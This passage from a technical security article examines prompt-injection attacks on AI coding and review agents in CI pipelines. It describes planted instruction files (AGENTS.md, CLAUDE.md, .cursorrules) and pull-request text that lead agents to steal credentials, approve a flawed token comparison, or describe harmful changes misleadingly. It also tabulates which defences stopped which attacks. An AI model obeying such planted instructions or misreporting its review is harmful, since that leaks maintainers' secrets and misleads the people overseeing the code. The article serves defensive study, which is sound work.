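OpenAI replied that the attack adds little to the risk from a compromised dependency. That is largely fair, because a library that can write `AGENTS.md` can also edit the source code directly. But the instruction file makes the harmful code harder to recognise, because the agent writes it as part of its task and describes the change misleadingly. NVIDIA reports a single demonstration and no success rate, so its report doesn't show how often Codex or any other agent would follow such instructions.

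NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies to exact versions, monitoring for unexpected file changes and protecting `AGENTS.md` from modification. Pinning stops a new malicious release from arriving unnoticed, but it does nothing if the pinned version is already malicious. In CI, running builds in a separate container that can't write to the agent's folder gives stronger protection. If the agent and the build must share a folder, the workflow can load the agent's instructions from a read-only location and turn off the search for other instruction files, where the agent's software allows it.

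Git's settings can change in the same way, because they are in the `.git` folder, which patches don't include. GitHub's safe-outputs specification describes an agent that plants a folder with false settings in its workspace. A program that holds a GitHub token might later treat the folder as a real checkout and run Git with those settings. To prevent this, GitHub's program uses a list of known checkouts before it searches the workspace. During a search, it reads only the setting it needs, with a command that doesn't run hooks or other programs.

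### Deny-lists and allow-lists

A deny-list names the files that a change may not touch, so it has to grow whenever a vendor introduces a new configuration file. GitHub (2026) introduced the feature in March 2026 for dependency manifests only. GitHub's *Releases* shows that `.githooks/`, `.husky/` and `DESIGN.md` joined the default list by April. An older copy of GitHub's documentation has no general rule for hidden folders, but by late May the list covered every top-level folder beginning with a dot. That rule protects a new tool's folder without GitHub having to add it by name.

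The documented rule applies to folders, so it still doesn't cover single files such as `.gitattributes` or `.cursorrules`, which holds instructions for the Cursor editor. Isbarov and colleagues cite AIShellJack, a test framework that planted instructions in `.cursorrules` files and got coding assistants to run malicious commands with a success rate of up to 84%. Those assistants ran in an editor with a developer present, so the figure doesn't apply directly to CI, but the attacks show that the file can be as dangerous as `CLAUDE.md`. The detailed table also omits `Makefile` and Rust's `Cargo.toml`.

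An allow-list names the only files that a change may touch. GitHub Agentic Workflows offers one through its `allowed-files` setting, and a change must pass both this check and the protected-files check. The next table shows why both are useful for a task that should change only the date library's code and tests. The allow-list contains `*.py` and `tests/**`, and the deny-list is GitHub's default.

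| Changed file | Deny-list | Allow-list | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dates.py` | accepts | accepts | accept |
| `agent-rules.toml`, for a new tool | accepts | refuses | refuse |
| `setup.py` | refuses | accepts | refuse |
| `tests/conftest.py` | accepts | accepts | accept |

The deny-list doesn't block the new tool's file because nobody has added it. The allow-list permits `setup.py`, which can run code when somebody installs the package, because `*.py` is too broad. Neither list blocks `tests/conftest.py`, so the maintainers would have to add it to their own path check or allow only named test files.

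Both lists also obstruct legitimate work. An agent that updates dependencies has to edit manifests and lockfiles, and one that maintains documentation will need to edit `README.md`. If maintainers set the protected-files policy to `allowed` for every workflow, they lose the protection where they need it most. A separate workflow for each task is safer. The workflow for dependency updates could set the policy to `allowed` but limit its allow-list to `pyproject.toml` and `uv.lock`, so that edits to all other files are still blocked. Its changes should go to a person who will check where the new packages come from.

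Maintainers can make narrower exceptions by listing files under `exclude` in the `protected-files` setting, which lets the agent edit them. `exclude` is easy to confuse with `excluded-files`, which removes files from the patch. A maintainer who adds `CLAUDE.md` to `exclude` to keep it out of the agent's changes will instead give the agent permission to change it.

Neither kind of list can distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones in ordinary source code. The wrongly indented version of `is_valid` is in `dates.py`, which the agent has to edit to do its job, and in another project the same mistake could let expired passwords through. Projects can use the rulesets that protect workflow files to also require a specialist's approval for changes to files that handle logins or encryption. Reviewers still need to read the rest of the code, because a path check wouldn't hold a harmful edit there.

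## What the defences stop when tested

The case for most of these protections rests on reasoning about how a pipeline works, but there is some experimental evidence on simpler defences. Isbarov and colleagues used GitInject, their framework for attacking live workflows, to test settings that maintainers can add to a workflow in which an agent reviews pull requests.

The researchers ran nine attacks, all delivered through a pull request. Four steal a credential, four make the reviewer overlook a planted flaw, and one is denial of wallet. Three of the thefts and three of the review manipulations use an instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md`, while the remaining theft and manipulation use the pull request's text. Because a defence can stop the agent from doing its job, the researchers also gave it five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing missing tests. They ran each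 attack and task five times per defence.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | What still got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | everything |
| Checkout step stores no token | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | all four review manipulations, theft of Google's model key, denial of wallet |
| Restricted tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | all four review manipulations, denial of wallet |
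| Markdown files removed | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | both attacks in the pull-request text, denial of wallet |
| Author filter | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | nothing |
| Advisory-only permissions | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | everything |
| No stored token, restricted tools and no Markdown | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | review manipulation in the pull-request text, denial of wallet |
| Those three plus the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | nothing |

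The researchers kept each attack's original workflow and model, and all nine attacks worked without a defence. The table therefore measures the effect of the settings and gives little evidence of how well the newest models would resist. The nine attacks were also hand-picked, so "2 of 9" doesn't mean that 22% of real attacks would succeed.

### What each setting changed

Stopping the checkout step from storing its token prevented three thefts and had no drawbacks, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it first. It didn't protect Google's model key, because the agent's own program holds that key and the checkout step never handles it.

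Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four thefts because the agent could no longer run the shell commands that read the credentials. It also blocked one ordinary task that needs the shell. The agent still loaded the attacker's instructions, and it doesn't need a shell to write a misleading review. The researchers also warn that a manipulated agent might leave a malicious file for a later step to run.

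Removing Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used an instruction file, because the agent had no file to load. It also hides genuine documentation changes from the reviewer. Other formats can carry instructions too. Gemini CLI loads custom commands from TOML files in the repository, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. A filter for `.md` files would miss both, though the researchers didn't test either as a route for attacks. Loading the agent's whole configuration from the base commit would avoid having to guess which formats can carry instructions.

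Advisory-only permissions let the agent comment on a pull request but not merge it. All nine attacks still succeeded, because an agent can leak a credential or overlook a flaw without merging anything. This result slightly understates the defence, because the experiment counted a review manipulation as successful when the review missed the flaw, even though a person would still have to decide whether to merge the change.

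Two attacks still succeeded when the token, tool and Markdown settings were combined. Restricting tools and removing Markdown each made one task fail, and the combination also made only one fail, so both settings probably affect the same task. The researchers recommend this combination for projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions. These projects can limit denial of wallet by checking the length of the pull request description before they call the model, although this will also reject some legitimate pull requests with long descriptions.

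### Why filtering authors scores so well

The author filter starts the agent only for pull requests from people on a trusted list. None of the nine attacks succeeded, but all of them came from outside that list, so the agent never read them and switching it off would have given the same result.

One task in five was lost in the experiment, but the loss in practice depends on who contributes to the project. A company whose employees write all the code would lose almost nothing, but an open-source library that gets most of its pull requests from strangers would lose most of its automatic reviews, including reviews of the changes its maintainers have most reason to check.

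The filter also doesn't help if the malicious instruction file is already on the main branch. An attacker could also get around it through a trusted coding agent. Suppose the date library's maintainers put their coding agent on the trusted list, and a stranger then writes an issue that persuades the agent to add an instruction file to its pull request. The filter would let the pull request through because it checks only which account opened the request, not whose text influenced the agent.

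### What remains untested

The GitInject experiment tested neither the full three-job split nor a diff-hash gate. The other large studies of these attacks, TaintAWI's survey of workflow files and the census of hidden text on GitHub, didn't test them either. No published experiment seems to have tested either defence, although one may have been overlooked.

We can still work out what each protection should do to the nine attacks. The next table gives these predictions, which nobody has measured.

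| Attack | Three-job split | Hash gate | Instructions loaded from the base commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft through an instruction file (3) | leaves little to steal | no effect | stops it |
| Credential theft through pull-request text (1) | leaves little to steal | no effect | no effect |
| Review manipulation through an instruction file (3) | no effect | no effect | stops it |
| Review manipulation through pull-request text (1) | no effect | no effect | no effect |
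| Denial of wallet (1) | no effect | no effect | no effect |

The hash gate has no effect on the nine attacks because none of them replaces a change after somebody has checked it. A fair test of the gate would need new attacks, such as one where the agent's code swaps the stored patch during the tests. This wouldn't be hard to set up, since adding a workflow to GitInject takes a YAML file and a short description, and a program could check the result by comparing the main branch with the approved tree.

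### When the reviewer misses the flaw

Review manipulation through pull-request text is the most worrying entry in the last table, because none of the three protections affects it. In the experiment, only the author filter stopped it.

The four review-manipulation scenarios all use the same kind of pull request, which adds a security module containing a flawed comparison of secret tokens. They differ in where the manipulation is:

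| Location of the manipulation | Models that missed the flaw | Models that resisted |
|---|---|---|
| `CLAUDE.md` | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| `AGENTS.md` | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
| `GEMINI.md` | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | none |
| Pull-request text | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | the other six |

Ordinary tests wouldn't catch this flaw because they check only whether the function accepts good tokens and rejects bad ones, which it does. But the comparison stops at the first character that differs, so it takes slightly longer when more of the guess is correct. An attacker can measure this time to work out the token piece by piece.

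Suppose a project counts the agent's review as an approval. The approval record contains the correct patch hash, base commit and tree, and the tests have passed on that tree. All of the gate's conditions hold, so the privileged job merges the flaw into the main branch unchanged. A signature on the approval record would also be genuine. The hash ensures that the merged change is the one the agent approved, but it can't detect a mistaken approval.

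Isbarov and colleagues find no setting that easily fixes this. For projects that must accept outside contributions, they suggest keeping the agent's role advisory or having a person review whatever it approves.

### Should an AI review count as an approval?

Until recently, Copilot's reviews were only advisory. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview in September in which Copilot's approval can count towards a project's required approvals. The feature is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and GitHub dismisses the approval when somebody pushes new commits.

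Dismissing old approvals closes the check-to-use gap, but it doesn't help when the reviewer misjudged the version it read. The path limit is more useful here, because a project could let Copilot approve documentation fixes and still require a person to approve changes to login code. It is also unclear from GitHub's announcement whether Copilot can approve a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it can, the rule that a developer's own approval doesn't count for a change they asked Copilot to make would be much weaker.

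Every Copilot review now begins by assessing whether the pull request is ready to approve, and many people will see that assessment even where it has no formal weight. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, more than 12,000 organizations run these reviews automatically on every pull request. A reviewer with a long queue may well rely on Copilot's assessment to decide whether to approve.

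AI reviewers also make mistakes when nobody is manipulating them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) tested two models on 492 pieces of AI-generated code, some correct and some not, along with descriptions of what the code should do. GPT-4o correctly judged whether the code was correct 68.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. These models are old, and current ones probably do much better. The test also used short programming exercises, which are easier to judge than a change to a large project.

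An AI review is still useful as advice because it can report real flaws, even if it misses others. But it is dangerous to treat a review that reports no flaws as evidence that the code is safe, because a manipulated reviewer can produce the same output as an unmanipulated one that found nothing.

### How closely people review agents' code

If AI review can only advise, much depends on human reviewers. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by agents, and the remaining 15.9% had a person involved in the review.

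The same study shows that AI authorship doesn't fully explain this. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 30.1% of the agents' pull requests had human participation, compared with 30.8% of the people's. Many projects evidently leave few traces of human review, whoever writes the code.

Using the counts in the study, people reviewed 16.5% of the human-written changes without any AI involvement, compared with 5.7% of the agents' changes. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of those on human-written changes. Such instructions are useful, but the person giving them may not have read the code.

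The records can understate or overstate how much review a change received. A maintainer may read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues would count that as no review. They also count "LGTM" ("looks good to me") as human review, alongside detailed criticism. They didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects, studied up to June 2026, were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. The rate of comments was far lower for what they call automated fleet accounts, presumably accounts that many agents use to submit code.

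This is compatible with the similar participation rates that Duma and colleagues found, because someone can take part in a review and still write little about a long change. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has improved or contains more routine lines. But anecdotal evidence supports the more worrying explanation, that reviewers check the code less closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

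Neither study measures how often a person would catch a planted flaw in an agent's change. Measuring this would require giving reviewers changes with known flaws and counting how many they find, with and without a reassuring AI review beside the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a questionnaire study of AI-written pull requests, calls for controlled studies of this kind, covering fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer without checking it). It also calls for research into which evidence helps a reviewer, such as test logs or a record of where the code came from. Without such measurements, we can't say how much protection a required human approval gives.

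Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they can't, development of that work stops until they can. The proposal is for companies that build advanced AI systems, and it would be too slow for every pull request. A smaller project could occasionally ask an approver to explain a change to a colleague. The paper cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation, so even occasional questions might have some effect.

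### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

Two disclosures from July 2026 describe flaws in how the systems around a model assign trust. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Novee Security found agent software from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that let later stages rely on earlier safety decisions that no longer held. It also reports that Anthropic issued patches and paid bounties, and that Google published an advisory with the maximum severity score. In *GitLost*, a disclosure by the security company Noma, Levi showed that a workflow built with GitHub Agentic Workflows gave an agent that read public issues access to private repositories. GitHub had not added the warning that Noma proposed for its documentation, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*.

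GitLost is a warning for anyone who relies on separate jobs. The maintainers had given the agent permission to read the private files and to request a public comment, so it didn't need a stolen credential. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that GitHub's guardrails should have prevented the leak but failed when the researchers changed the wording. Even read-only access is dangerous if it extends to the organization's private code, so an agent that answers strangers should be able to read only the repository where they post.

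Both disclosures are demonstrations by researchers. Noma and the GitInject team each used their own repositories. The demonstrations prove that the attacks can work under the tested configurations, but they don't show that criminals have used them or how many projects share those configurations.

There is less evidence from real attacks. The hackerbot-claw pull request and the 43 attacks in the hidden-text census were real attempts, but not necessarily successful ones. In the Cline incident, somebody published an unauthorised release, but public evidence doesn't confirm that the thief got the token by manipulating the agent.

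Some successful attacks may also have gone unnoticed. A leaked token can show up in a comment or on a bill, but a reviewer that misses a flaw on purpose is hard to tell from one that misses it by accident.

### Testing one's own pipeline

GitInject's comparison suggests that maintainers shouldn't rely on existing benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools to tell them whether their own pipeline is safe. AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked on GitHub (71.4%), and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14. With so few attacks, AgentDojo's rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 45% to 88%.

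Overall accuracy can be misleading when comparing these test tools. InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live result in 79.7% of cases, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo. They did better because 55 of the 69 attacks failed on GitHub, so a program that labels every attack "safe" would also be right 79.7% of the time. The number of working attacks a tool finds is a more useful basis for choosing one.

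AgentDojo's eight false alarms have a similar cause to its misses. In the simulation, an agent could read a token from an environment variable or send data to an outside server. On the real runner, a sandbox removed the variable and the network rules blocked the connection. Isbarov and colleagues stress that these benchmarks were not designed for CI, and that a simulator which included the runner's files and settings would narrow the gap.

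The alternative is to run the real workflow in a throwaway repository, with the same triggers, permissions and software versions but fake credentials. The tester needs an outside account as well as the owner's, because an attack can work from one and fail from the other, as GitInject's log attack did. If the project's coding agent pushes to branches of the original repository, the tester should also try attacks through those branches.

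Live tests are slower than local ones but still practical. A GitInject run typically takes one or two minutes, while a local test that sends the reconstructed prompt straight to the model takes under five seconds. The researchers developed attacks locally, then confirmed the promising ones on GitHub. This approach is reasonable as long as nobody treats a failed local attack as proof that the pipeline is safe.

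A test of the job separation doesn't need a model. If the untrusted job is supposed to be safe even under an attacker's control, the tester can replace the agent with a script that searches for the fake credentials and tries to write to the repository. This is a stricter test than prompt injection, because a model might refuse to look for a token and the tester would wrongly conclude that the job had none. The script's result also doesn't depend on which model the project uses.

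The gate itself needs testing. The tester can swap the stored patch, push a commit after the approval, merge another change while the approval is pending, and add an edit to a workflow file. The log should show that the job stopped for the expected reason or, for the late commit, that it merged only the approved version. Checking only that nothing was merged is not enough, because a lost network connection can also stop a job. The tester also needs to confirm that a legitimate change passes, since a gate that rejects everything would block every attack.

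Review manipulation is harder to test because the evidence is an omission from the review. GitInject runs the reviewer on the same flawed change with and without the manipulation. If the reviewer reports the flaw only in the clean run, the manipulation worked. If it misses the flaw both times, the reviewer wasn't good enough even without manipulation, which casts doubt on its other reviews. A person should read the results, because a model grading them may also make mistakes. The maintainers should repeat the test whenever they change the reviewer's model or software.
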